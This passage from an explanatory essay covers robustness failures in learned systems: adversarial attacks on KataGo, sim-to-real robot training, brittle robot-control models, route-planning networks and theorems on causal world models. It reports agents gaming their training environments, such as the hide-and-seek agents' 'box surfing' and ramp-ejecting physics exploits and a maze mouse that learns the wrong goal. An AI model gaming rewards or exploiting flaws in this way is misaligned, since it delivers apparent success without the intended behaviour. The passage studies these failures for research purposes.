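One of Wang's co-authors, a Go novice, beat the attacker by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. The attacker also played over 2,300 games on a public Go server and ranked around 17 kyu, a novice's rank. The results are circular, as in rock-paper-scissors, because KataGo beats professionals, the attacker beats KataGo, and novices can beat the attacker.

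### The cyclic blind spot

The attacker starts by building a small group in an area where KataGo is strong. KataGo surrounds this group with stones that join into a ring. The attacker then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. If KataGo does not respond, the attacker fills the remaining empty points next to the ring and captures all of it, which is usually enough to win.

KataGo can normally save the ring by capturing the small group inside it. In one game the researchers analysed, the attacker began the inner group at move 20 and the encirclement at move 74, and KataGo could have saved its stones at any time until move 189. Even a player with only a few months' experience might have found a saving move. But KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of such a game, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

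To check that the ring itself causes the error, Wang and colleagues changed the colour of one stone so that the ring no longer closed. This hardly affected the score and did not change which groups were safe or which moves were best, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently.

### Transfer to other programs

The trained attacker did much worse against programs it had not trained against. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, two other self-taught programs. It still used KataGo's network to predict their moves, so its predictions were often wrong. Even these few wins are notable, since the best human players almost never beat either program.

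The attack transferred more successfully when a person played it. Kellin Pelrine, a co-author and strong amateur player, learned it from the attacker's game records and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based bot run by someone else. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat virtually anyone. He beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move, and other people have since used the attack against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

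Pelrine's strategy is elegant as defined here. A player has to lure the program into surrounding a small group, surround the resulting ring, and capture it before the program reacts, while holding enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game. This still takes considerable skill. The LessWrong post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* compares Pelrine's level to that of an international master in chess.

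The cyclic attack exploits a quirk of Go programs, a blind spot that human opponents do not share. An exploit is less brittle when the quirk it depends on is more common. Thompson's tone detector depended on the electrical details of one chip, so moving it to another chip was enough to disturb it. The cyclic attack depends on an error that many separately developed Go programs make, so it is robust across a large set of opponents.

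An attacker can be more brittle than the flaw it exploits, because it may also rely on other features of its victim's play. In *Iterated adversarial training*, FAR.AI, the research group behind much of this work, describes a later cyclic attacker that fails when a single KataGo setting is changed. The researchers expected that training against the changed setting would have produced a different attacker. So when an exploit stops working, the underlying flaw may still be there.

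### Attempted defences

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 per cent of training games from hand-written positions with rings, a share that later grew to a few tenths of a per cent. The original attacker eventually stopped winning, but Tseng and colleagues trained new attackers. One beat the December 2023 network with a variant of the cyclic attack. Another used a "gift" attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then cannot recapture because Go forbids repeating an earlier board position.

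Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training. The cyclic attacker's win rate fell from 65 to 3 per cent, and the gift attacker's from 91 to 0 per cent. Tseng and colleagues then adapted an older cyclic attacker to the May 2024 network, and the adapted attacker won 75 per cent of games. The adaptation took 293 GPU-days (days of work by one graphics processor), less than 1 per cent of the roughly 41,500 used to train the network.

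For their second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training the defender and training an attacker for nine rounds. The final defender won most games against every attacker it had trained against, but newly trained attackers could still defeat it. The defence also seems to have weakened the network's ordinary play, since it lost 66 per cent of games against its undefended predecessor when both used equal search.

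The third defence used a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly, instead of a convolutional network. Each layer of KataGo's convolutional network passes information only between nearby points. A commenter on *Go has been un-solved* thought this could explain why rings cause trouble, since information about a large group has to travel from stone to stone. Tseng and colleagues trained a vision transformer by self-play to about the level of top professionals, but it had the same weakness. It lost 2.5 per cent of games even to the original attacker, which had never trained against it.

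The table gives win rates for the original attacker and for attackers trained against each defence. The last column includes any training that an attacker inherited from an earlier attacker.

| Defence | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's computation as share of defender's |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, 2022 network | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
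| Hand-written positions, December 2023 (gift attack) | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| More positions, May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| More positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of training | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of training (separate attacker) | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

Training the transformer's attacker took a substantial amount of compute compared with training the transformer itself, mainly because the transformer had received little training. That row is evidence about what causes the blind spot rather than how much compute it takes to exploit it.

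The nine-round defence made attacks harder. The separate attacker in the table won only 4 per cent of games when the defender used 4,096 visits. But none of the defended networks met a standard that Tseng and colleagues call human robustness. A system fails it if a person of ordinary skill, taking over at well-chosen moments without hindsight, would consistently do substantially better. In Go, an amateur can avoid the networks' losing mistakes almost every time.

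A defender trained against a fixed attack usually beats that attack, and this training takes relatively little computation. In the nine-round experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training the defenders. But each defence generalises poorly to other versions of the attack, even when people find the differences trivial.

Convolutional networks are not the sole cause, and Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely remaining one, because an opponent with identical reasoning may discourage exploration. A commenter on FAR.AI's post *Beyond the Board* suggests a compatible explanation, that what the network learns from fights between large groups, which are common in ordinary Go, does not carry over well to rings, which are rare. Many separate flaws may therefore remain, with each attacker finding one or two and then specialising. Training against a varied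 population of opponents might expose more flaws, but Tseng and colleagues did not test that.

Their tests also left out the larger networks KataGo began releasing in May 2024, so these win rates may not apply to current versions. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still lists KataGo's exploitability among the known imperfections of such programs. KataGo has since gained experimental support for training transformers, according to NewReleases' *lightvector/KataGo v1.16.5*, but the earlier transformer result gives reason to doubt that this change alone will remove the blind spot.

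Self-play has also left weaknesses in other games. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) reports that self-taught programs for small poker games and several other tasks are brittle when an attacker removes some of their available moves, and that the attack transfers between programs. A Go opponent cannot remove moves in this way, so the result is evidence of a related weakness rather than the same one.

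### When ordinary strength is enough

In ordinary play, KataGo is still stronger than any person. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it 2–1 in a three-game match, but he started each game with two extra stones. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) puts that advantage at about 18.5 points and reports that Shin was not confident he could win consistently even with it. According to International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*, he said before the match that beating such a program in an even game was currently impossible.

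The world's best player therefore needed a two-stone advantage against KataGo, while an amateur using the cyclic attack could give KataGo nine stones and still win. The two results come from different versions of KataGo, and the later version had trained on cyclic positions. Still, they show that a program's strength in ordinary games is a poor guide to its worst-case performance.

Whether the worst case matters depends largely on who chooses the conditions. Suppose KataGo wins 99.9 per cent of ordinary games against people, but 3 per cent of games against the cyclic attack. If the same kind of position arises by accident in one game in 10,000, KataGo still wins 99.89 per cent of games overall. Against an opponent who sets up the attack every time, it wins 3 per cent.

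A system that performs well on average is therefore good enough as a training partner or a tool for analysing games, where nobody gains by steering it into a rare mistake. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo in these ways since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these flaws before them. Good average performance is not enough where someone can practise against a copy of the system and profit when it fails, and Wang and colleagues give automated financial trading as an example. It may also be inadequate without an attacker, if even one failure would be unacceptable.

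## Robots and racing cars trained in simulation

KataGo practised against opponents that shared its blind spots. A robot that practises in a simulator has a similar problem, because longer training doesn't correct the simulator's mistakes about friction, weight and delay. Engineers accept this because practice on real robots is slow and wears them out.

### How a policy learns a simulator's errors

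Reinforcement learning makes actions more likely if they led to high reward in training, whether that reward came from skill or from exploiting an error in the simulated physics.

Even a modest error in simulated friction can make an optimised grip fail. Suppose a gripper holds an object weighing 4 newtons between two fingers, each pressing with force F. Friction can support a weight of 2μF, where μ is the friction coefficient. If the simulator sets μ to 0.8 and training penalises effort, the best squeeze is 4/(2 × 0.8) = 2.5 newtons. On a real surface with μ = 0.6, that squeeze supports only 3 newtons and the object falls. A less efficient policy that squeezed twice as hard would have held the object, because it would have kept the safety margin that optimisation removed.

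Other policies do things that are physically impossible. In 2019 OpenAI trained simulated teams to play hide-and-seek in an arena with movable boxes and ramps. Hiders learned to build shelters, and seekers learned to climb onto a box and ride it across the floor to look over the walls. This "box surfing" worked because agents could push themselves even when they were not on the ground. In some games, hiders used flaws in how the simulator handled contact between objects to force the ramps out of the arena, so seekers could not climb them.

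These exploits were robust within the simulation. Rooms and starting positions varied from game to game, but every game used the same physics engine, and box surfing would have failed immediately under real-world physics.

### Domain randomisation

Engineers can make such errors less useful by varying the simulator itself:

1. List the properties that the simulator may have wrong, such as friction, mass, motor delays, colours and lighting.
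2. Choose a range for each property, wide enough to include the real value.
3. Draw a new value for every property at the start of each practice run.
4. Train the policy on its reward in that run, without telling it the values.
5. Repeat over many runs, then test the policy on the real machine.

Training maximises the average of V(π, θ) over the chosen ranges, where V(π, θ) is the expected reward of policy π under θ, one complete set of values. This applies the earlier remedy of scoring candidates in several environments, so a policy no longer benefits from relying on one exact value. Sticky actions similarly discourage reliance on exact timing, and Thompson and Layzell applied the same remedy by scoring candidates on four real chips.

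If μ varies between 0.4 and 0.8, a policy that always squeezes with 5 newtons will hold the object in every run. A policy that can sense slipping can do better by tightening its grip only when the object starts to slip. Randomisation therefore tends to produce either a cautious strategy or one that adapts. But if the real surface has a μ of 0.3, the object needs 6.7 newtons and both policies may fail, because neither was trained on a surface that slippery.

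OpenAI's best-known use of the method, also from 2019, was a robot hand that manipulated a Rubik's cube after training only in simulation. A conventional algorithm chose the turns, and a neural network controlled the five fingers that made them. Training began with a single set of physical values and automatically widened their ranges as the network improved. The real hand could still make most of its moves while wearing a rubber glove, with two fingers tied together, or while someone prodded it with a toy giraffe, although none of these conditions had been part of its training. However, it failed most of its attempts at the hardest scrambles.

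### Robot models that repeat memorised movements

Many recent robots use vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. Researchers usually compare them on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks such as putting a bottle in a basket. The models learn each task from 50 human demonstrations. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, point out that the standard test repeats the training tasks with the objects moved so slightly that a person would not notice.

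A modified version of LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated robot tasks, changes one thing at a time: the look of the objects, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task or the surroundings. Models that scored above 90 per cent on the original fell to zero on many of the tests with changed positions or tasks. π0.5, the strongest of the three models tested, still succeeded in 38 per cent of attempts on one group of tasks after the objects had moved, while the other two scored zero.

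The failures resembled those of recorded inputs that keep playing after they no longer match the game. When a can of soup stood where the salad dressing had been, a model told to pick up the dressing reached for the soup. When the researchers removed the bottle and left its place empty, the gripper closed on nothing. Replacing the instruction with "xxx" hardly changed the movement.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models under seven kinds of change. The table gives percentage success rates for three of the models and for a variant of the first without a wrist camera.

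| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | Same, no wrist camera | π0 | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1 | 95.3 | 94.2 | 95.2 |
| Camera viewpoint | 59.7 | 16.8 | 15.8 | 4.3 |
| Arm's starting pose | 37.2 | 43.7 | 6.6 | 50.3 |
| Instruction wording | 81.5 | 73.2 | 61.0 | 71.8 |
| Lighting | 85.8 | 68.2 | 79.6 | 59.1 |
| Background | 92.4 | 92.5 | 78.5 | 80.0 |
| Image noise | 76.7 | 51.4 | 79.4 | 25.3 |
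| Object layout | 77.1 | 72.3 | 70.4 | 34.3 |

Across all ten models, changes to the camera and to the starting pose each lowered performance by about 60 percentage points on average. Some camera changes were tilts of as little as 2 degrees, but others doubled the camera's distance from the scene. The wrist camera helped because it moves with the arm and the test altered only the other camera.

Rewording the instruction reduced success less, by about 25 points, but this robustness came from largely ignoring the instruction. When Fei and colleagues deleted the instruction altogether, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on one group of tasks. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and the model usually went for the original object.

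Such a model is closed-loop in design but behaves partly like an open-loop recording. However, blacking out every camera reduced success almost to zero, so the models do depend on what they see.

Combined changes did more damage than the separate results would predict. If one change left 80 per cent of a model's successes and another left 50 per cent, independent effects would leave 40 per cent. For every pair of changes that Fei and colleagues tested on OpenVLA-OFT, the model kept a smaller share of its successes than this calculation predicts. Testing one change at a time can therefore make a policy look more robust than it is.

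Varied training data evidently fixes some weaknesses more than others. Retraining a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful runs in varied scenes raised its success rate under camera changes from 55.6 to 92.8 per cent, but raised its success rate from new starting poses only from 21.7 to 30.3 per cent.

### Results from 2026

Newer models lose much less on the same test. *MachEmbodied-U0* (2026) reports 99.0 per cent on LIBERO and 82.5 per cent on LIBERO-Plus without training on the changed scenes. *RoboSeed* (2026) found a drop from 96.75 to 80.03 per cent for another model, ABot-M0. *ΔWAM* (2026) reaches 87.8 per cent overall and 96.2 per cent with new starting poses, where most of the 2025 models had failed.

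Many of these models still perform poorly when the camera angle changes. The model in *ZimaBlue* (2026) scored 58.1 per cent under camera changes, and 95.4 per cent after training on LIBERO-Plus data. *VersaCamVLA* (2026) describes a multi-camera model that lost 0.81 points when its cameras were moved to unfamiliar positions in another simulator, compared with 16 for π0.5.

A good result on one set of changes may not carry over to another. *ΔWAM* reports a score of 85.7 per cent for π0.5 on LIBERO-Plus. But when LIBERO-PRO swaps the positions of objects, π0.5 succeeds in at most 20 per cent of attempts on three of the four groups of tasks.

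Singh and Kanjilal (2026), in *RageVLA*, attacked the memorised positions directly. They cut each human demonstration into phases, such as approaching or grasping, and linked each phase to one object. They then moved the objects at random and recalculated the gripper's path:

new gripper pose = (new object pose) × (old object pose)⁻¹ × (old gripper pose).

The formula preserves the gripper's position relative to the object. If the gripper came down on the left side of a bowl, it still does so after the bowl is moved, and its approach turns with the bowl. A simulator replayed each new path, and only successful paths entered the training set, which grew to 132,610 paths. The policy also receives a list of the objects and their estimated positions, so it doesn't have to work out the layout from raw images.

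The policy scored 0.72 on LIBERO-PRO overall, against 0.53 for π0.5. It still succeeded in 86.5 per cent of attempts when a target object was 28 cm from its usual place. To check that the policy used the list of positions, Singh and Kanjilal shuffled it while leaving the camera images correct, and success fell from 96.5 to 21.5 per cent. One of the policy's weakest results came from changes in the objects' appearance, the one factor the training data had not varied. The evidence comes from the system's developers and from a single training run.

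Singh and Kanjilal also show that part of the collapse in 2025 came from the test, because scores on changed tasks depend on which instruction the evaluation passes to the model. On these tasks, π0.5 scored 0.01 on the public leaderboard but 0.26 in an independent evaluation that took its instructions from the same source as Singh and Kanjilal. Their own policy scored 0.52.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used no demonstrations in *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*, so their model had no human movements to memorise. A general-purpose language model receives camera images, reasons in words and outputs the next position for the gripper. The robot's controller carries out the move, and the model then receives new images. The only reward in training was 1 for a completed task and 0 otherwise.

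This model succeeds in 74.4 per cent of attempts on ordinary LIBERO tasks, well below the best demonstration-trained models, but in 57.4 per cent when given a new task in a familiar scene. Tang and colleagues compare this second result with 0.75 per cent for π0.5, but that figure comes from earlier work and is affected by the instruction problem, so the 26 per cent from the later evaluation is a fairer comparison. After further training in a second simulator, the model succeeded in 60 per cent of 30 trials on a real two-armed robot it had never controlled, while the original language model succeeded in none. With only 30 trials, the margin of error is wide, from roughly 42 to 75 per cent.

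Passing positions to the robot's controller probably helped. The policy never has to learn how a simulated motor responds, so it can pick up fewer of the simulator's errors.

### Readable and neural racing drivers

Some researchers avoid neural networks and search for policies written as short programs. Studies repeatedly found that these programs coped better with new conditions than neural networks did, which suggested that readable strategies are also more robust. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025) re-examined several of these studies in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*.

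One 2018 paper tested driving programs in a car-racing simulator called TORCS. A typical program keeps the engine speed higher when the car is almost exactly in the middle of the track and lower otherwise. The programs finished laps on tracks they had not trained on, while neural networks, which had driven faster in training, crashed. Rajabpour and colleagues suspected that the programs generalised because they drove slowly, which makes an unfamiliar sharp bend easier to get round without crashing.

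They tested this by changing the reward. For a car pointing straight along the track at speed V, at distance d from the centre line, the reward is

V × (β − d).

Going faster increases the reward only while d is less than β. The original experiments used β = 1. Rajabpour and colleagues used β = 0.5, so going faster stopped increasing the reward at half the original distance from the centre. The table gives average lap times and the share of cautious networks that finished on each new track.

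| Track | Program | Original network | Cautious network |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 |
| G-Track-2 | 1:40 | crashed | 1:48 (76%) |
| E-Road | 1:51 | crashed | 1:54 (69%) |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 |
| Alpine-2 | 3:16 | crashed | 3:13 (100%) |
| Ruudskogen | 3:19 | crashed | 2:46 (100%) |

The cautious networks mostly generalised, so a driver does not have to be readable to cope with a new track. But they were harder to train. Only 13 of 30 learned to complete G-Track-1 and 4 of 15 learned Aalborg, and the percentages cover only those networks. Someone choosing a driver could discard the failures while still on the training track, but four successes on the harder track are not many.

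Speed may not explain the whole gap. On G-Track-1 the programs were faster than the cautious networks, yet all three generalised to both new tracks. The results for the original networks also come from the 2018 study, not from a rerun with identical settings. The reverse experiment, optimising a program until it drives as fast as the original networks, has not been done. Rajabpour and colleagues predict that such a program would also crash.

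In a second case, the networks had failed because they were given too much information. Agents learned tasks on small grids and were then tested on grids of 100 by 100 squares. Networks given the whole grid as input scored zero or close to it on the large grids. A simpler network, given only the neighbouring squares and its own last action, got perfect scores on four of five tasks at both sizes and matched or beat the programs on all five. An agent with only this information can learn to follow the right-hand wall of a maze, which works in a maze of any size.

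A third task, leaving a tight parking space, had no clear winner. Programs solved 26 per cent of the training cases and 16 per cent of the tighter test cases, while networks solved 86 and 18 per cent. The programs' success rate fell less, mainly because it started lower. But two of the 30 programs solved every test case, and no network did.

Rajabpour and colleagues still expect programs to have an advantage on tasks that need organised memory. They used a language model to evolve a program for mazes with few walls to follow, and the result was breadth-first search, a standard method that finds a route in a maze of any size. Neural networks rarely solved even the small mazes. The comparison was uneven because the program could read the position of every wall and of the goal, while the task as they describe it lets an agent sense only the squares around it.

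*COvolve* (Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) still lists better generalisation among the advantages of writing policies as programs. The racing and grid results suggest a narrower explanation. A short program uses few inputs, and a search through programs often stops well short of the fastest solution. Both protect against quirks, but engineers can also limit a neural network's inputs and stop optimising it before it reaches the fastest solution. Programs are also readable, so a person can check one for dependence on a quirk before using it.

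### Minimax regret training

Domain randomisation maximises a policy's average score across its training environments, so a policy can fail badly in rare conditions and still score well. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem with a simulated mouse that earns 1 point for reaching cheese in a maze. The cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner. A mouse that always runs to that corner finds the cheese in almost every maze, but it has learned the wrong goal, a failure called goal misgeneralisation.

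If the cheese is outside the corner in a fraction α of the training mazes, a policy of always running to the corner earns an average reward of about 1 − α, out of a maximum of 1. When α is 0.001, the average is about 0.999. Real training stops near the optimum. If it stops at any policy within ε of the optimum, it can stop at this wrong policy whenever α is no larger than ε.

The alternative is to train on the mazes where the policy does worst. This table uses three mazes to show a flaw in plain worst-case training.

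| Maze | Best possible score | Runs to corner | Finds cheese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in corner | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cheese elsewhere | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cheese walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both policies have a worst score of 0, because nobody can reach the cheese in the third maze. An opponent that picks the lowest-scoring maze can keep choosing that one and teach the mouse nothing. Regret avoids the problem by measuring how far a policy falls short of the best achievable result:

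regret(π, θ) = the highest V(π′, θ) for any policy π′ − V(π, θ).

The corner-runner has a regret of 1 in the second maze and 0 in the third, while the cheese-finder has zero regret in every maze. Minimax regret training searches for the policy whose largest regret is smallest. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within ε of this optimum also scores within ε of the best possible result on any mixture of the mazes in the set, however rare some of them were in training. The proof assumes that the policy can see the whole maze and that an ideal opponent finds the maze with the highest regret.

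Practical methods approximate that opponent. One stores the mazes with the highest estimated regret, trains the agent on them and occasionally draws new mazes to compare with them. A more advanced method, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to the stored mazes. Regret is usually estimated as the agent's best score so far in a maze minus its current average there. For comparison, the researchers also used an exact solver to find the best possible score.

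When the cheese was usually in the corner, agents trained with domain randomisation learned to run to the corner wherever the cheese was, until about 10 per cent of training mazes had the cheese elsewhere. All the regret methods succeeded at 1 per cent. ACCEL with the exact solver succeeded in all three of the study's environments, even when only one training maze in 100,000 was of the rare kind.

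Regret-based training failed in a harder game when it had to estimate regret from past scores. In this game, a mouse collects keys and uses them to open chests, which give the reward. Training mazes mostly had 3 keys and 10 chests, so gathering every key made sense. Test mazes had 10 keys and 3 chests, so a mouse that kept gathering keys wasted its time. Here ACCEL did worse than domain randomisation.

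The cause is the regret estimate, which is the agent's best past score minus its current score. Suppose the agent could open three chests in a maze but opens one and has never opened more. Its estimated regret is 0, although its true regret is 2. Chests were scarce in the rare mazes, so a lucky high score was unlikely, and the method passed over the mazes it needed. The method also cannot find these mazes if they never appear, unless its random edits can create them.

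Minimax regret protects only against conditions that the simulator can produce and score correctly. It could also make an agent more likely to learn a physics exploit. If a bug allows an enormous score in one maze, that score becomes the best achievable result there, and a policy that doesn't use the bug has high regret. The training method would then keep returning to that maze until the agent learned the exploit.

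## A route planner that fails on detours

Some robot models repeat movements from their training data and fail when an object has moved. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar weakness in neural networks that give directions in Manhattan. One network found the shortest route on 97 per cent of trips between pairs of places it had not seen together in training, but its success rate fell by a third when occasional detours took it off that route. The researchers wanted to know whether such networks form a world model, an internal representation of how their environment works, which here would be a street map.

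### Training on taxi routes

Vafa and colleagues represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 street segments, and took pick-up and drop-off points from real taxi records. Each training example gave an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions from one to the other. The researchers trained transformers, the type of network used in language models, to predict the next direction without giving them a map.

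One training set contained only shortest routes. Another contained routes that would be shortest if traffic slowed some streets. The third contained random walks through the city.

In the detour test, each network chose its moves one at a time. At each move, the researchers had a fixed chance of replacing its choice with the legal move it had rated lowest, provided that the taxi could still reach its destination. The table gives the percentage of trips that stayed on real streets and arrived.

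| Training routes | Number of routes | No detours | 1% chance per move | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 2.9 million | 99 | 66 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortest with traffic | 31 million | 96 | 64 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walks | 91 million | 99 | 100 | 100 | 93 | 51 |

The 1 per cent is the chance of a forced move at each step. Every street stayed open, so a detour only put the taxi on an unfamiliar route through the same city. When detours were chosen at random instead of being the lowest-rated moves, the shortest-route network succeeded on 69 per cent of trips at the same 1 per cent chance.

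These figures suggest that a single detour was usually enough to make that network fail. Its training routes averaged about 38 moves, and 0.99³⁸ is about 0.68, so roughly a third of trips that long would include at least one detour, which is close to the share of trips that failed.

The random-walk network handled detours far better, but it also had the most training data and about 17 times as many parameters as the shortest-route network. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, because the network trained on routes with traffic was just as large but no more robust than the small one. Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in the board game Othello. When they replaced 10 per cent of moves with random legal ones, a network trained on championship games produced a valid game only 5 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for a network trained on synthetic games. Varied training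 data seems to produce a more robust network, even if much of that data shows poor play or inefficient routes.

### Recovering a map from the routes

All three networks almost always suggested a legal next turn, but that is weak evidence that they had learned a map. Vafa and colleagues give the example of Connect Four with 1,000 rows, played until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random makes legal moves in more than 99 per cent of positions, because columns are rarely full.

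To see what map a network's routes implied, they used this procedure:

1. Mark Manhattan's intersections on a blank map, and have the network generate 6,400 routes between random pairs of them.
2. Follow each route move by move, using a street that is already on the map if one leads in the right direction.
3. Otherwise, add the real street in that direction, if there is one.
4. If there is no such street, invent one to a nearby intersection, choosing the endpoint that lets the route continue for longest.

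The procedure invents a street only when the network makes an impossible move. It limits how long invented streets can be and how many can leave an intersection, and it gives up on routes that do not fit.

The map from the random-walk network included streets labelled north-west that led east, and others that would have needed flyovers. To test whether scattered mistakes could explain these streets, the researchers added random errors to correct routes, at the network's own error rate, and built a map from them in the same way. This map was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the network was very far from having recovered the street map.

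But this same network still finished half its trips when detours replaced three quarters of its moves, which is hard to explain if its map was so bad.

### Looking inside the network

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) suggest in *World Modeling in Transformers* that a network can have a good map and still give impossible directions if it loses track of where it is. The reconstruction procedure cannot distinguish this failure from a bad map, because it treats every impossible move as a street.

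Researchers could identify the taxi's current position from the random-walk network's internal activity with at least 90 per cent accuracy for 99.6 per cent of intersections. They then edited the activity to represent a different intersection, one move from the destination. In 93 per cent of 200 trials, the network then made the correct move from the new position. It never made that move without the edit. The network therefore uses this representation to choose its moves.

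The impossible moves come mostly from interference between the overlapping patterns of activity that the network uses to represent thousands of intersections. When the taxi has made many moves but is still far from its destination, which was very rare in training, the pattern for its true position weakens. The pattern for another intersection can then dominate, and the network may choose a move that is legal there but impossible from the taxi's true position. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct pattern after every move, success on a severe detour test rose from 63 to 72 per cent.

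The networks trained on shortest routes did much worse on the same measures. In the one trained without traffic, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 12.7 per cent of intersections. They could predict which intersection a move led to in 23.5 per cent of cases, compared with 89.2 per cent for the random-walk network. The network trained without traffic had learned roughly which direction its destination was in, which is enough to help on familiar routes. The original conclusion therefore holds up well for the networks that failed after one detour, but not for the sturdier random-walk network.

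A network can learn a better map without becoming much better at navigation. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trained networks to predict both the next turn and their own next internal state. When Beckmann and colleagues compared two networks of equal size trained on random walks, the added objective raised the accuracy of street predictions from 82 to 95 per cent, but success on detours only from 77.5 to 78.5 per cent.

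Some of the original researchers found a similar gap between prediction and understanding in astronomy. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) describes a transformer that accurately predicted the paths of planets. When the researchers used it to predict forces, its predictions followed a nonsensical law instead of Newton's law of gravity. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that this happened even with training sets as large as 20 billion tokens, the units of data a transformer reads.

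### Why robust agents need a causal model

These experiments show that a network can perform well without a good world model. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) asked when good performance requires one.

Suppose a driver has to choose between a bridge and a tunnel before seeing the traffic. The bridge is 10 minutes faster than the tunnel when it's clear and 20 minutes slower when it's jammed. Jams may be more likely when there is a football match.

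A causal model specifies which variables directly affect which others, and how likely each outcome is given its direct causes. An intervention is a change made from outside, such as cancelling the match or blocking the bridge. We cannot predict the effect of an intervention from correlations alone. For example, if matches and jams tend to occur together, cancelling matches will reduce jams only if matches help cause the jams.

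Richens and Everitt proved that if an agent has zero regret (no shortfall from the best achievable result) under a large enough set of interventions, an observer can use the agent's choices alone to work out the causal model of everything that affects its results. If the regret is at most δ, the observer gets an approximate model, with errors that grow in proportion to δ when δ is small. Conversely, anyone with an approximately correct causal model can find strategies with low regret.

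The bridge example shows how the proof works. Let p be the probability of a jam when we make sure that a match takes place. The bridge's expected advantage is then 10(1 − p) − 20p, or 10 − 30p minutes. If an optimal driver takes the bridge, we learn only that p is at most a third. To find its exact value, we hold a lottery and tell the driver the odds. With probability q there is a match and traffic responds normally, and with probability 1 − q we block the bridge. The bridge's expected advantage is now

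q(10 − 30p) − 20(1 − q).

When q is small, the driver should take the tunnel, and when q is close to 1, the driver should take the bridge. The best choice changes where the expression equals zero, at q = 2/(3(1 − p)). So if the driver switches at q = 5/6, p must be 0.2.

Suppose we repeat this with the match cancelled, and the driver switches at about 0.70. This means the probability of a jam without a match is only 0.05, so matches do cause jams. If we leave the match schedule alone, the same method gives the overall probability of a jam. If that is 0.08, there must be a match on one day in five, because 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.08. We now have the complete causal model from observing only which road the driver took.

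A driver with some regret may switch a little early or late. If the regret can be up to 1 minute, the probability of a jam could be from 0.16 to 0.24 with a match and from 0 to 0.10 without one, so we can still tell that matches make jams more likely. If the regret can be up to 3 minutes, the ranges widen to 0.08 to 0.32 and 0 to 0.19. These overlap, so we can no longer tell from the driver's choices whether matches cause jams.

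### How large the set of changes must be

Always taking the bridge is the best strategy on both ordinary days and match days, and a driver can follow it without knowing anything about football. A driver could therefore have zero regret in the nominal environment, and after either change to the match schedule, without any causal model. The theorem applies only if the changes include conditions that make the tunnel the better choice, and enough of them to locate the switching points.

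Richens and Everitt use a very large set of interventions, which contains every local intervention on every variable in the environment and every random mixture of these. A local intervention changes one variable without reference to the others. They expect robustness to a smaller set to reveal less of the causal model, but still some of it. Their proof also excludes certain finely balanced environments and requires the observer to know how outcomes translate into results for the agent, such as minutes saved or lost.

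The agent is told which intervention has taken place, just as the driver was told the odds. This makes the theorem stronger, because an agent that can handle unannounced changes can also handle announced ones by ignoring the announcement.

A more serious restriction is that the agent's decision must not affect the conditions that determine its result, just as the driver's choice doesn't cause the jam. In route planning, robot control and most games, each action changes the situation the agent faces next, so the theorem does not cover them. Richens and Everitt expect the theorem can be extended, since the assumption mainly simplifies the proof.

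The theorem also covers only what information an agent has, not how the agent stores or uses it. An enormous lookup table with the right choice for every intervention would satisfy the theorem, even if no part of the table looked like a causal diagram.

### Agents that reach many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a related result in *General agents contain world models* for agents whose actions do affect their environment. The environment's rules stay the same, but the agent has to achieve many different goals. A goal can be a sequence of subgoals, such as cleaning the kitchen and then returning to a charger, or a choice between sequences. Its depth n is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence.

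Let P be the probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state. Suppose that for every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. An observer can then estimate P from the agent's choices with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.5 and n = 51, the error is at most 0.10 for a perfect agent and at most 0.14 for one that succeeds only half as often as the best possible agent. Long sequences are hard enough that even moderate success at them requires accurate knowledge.

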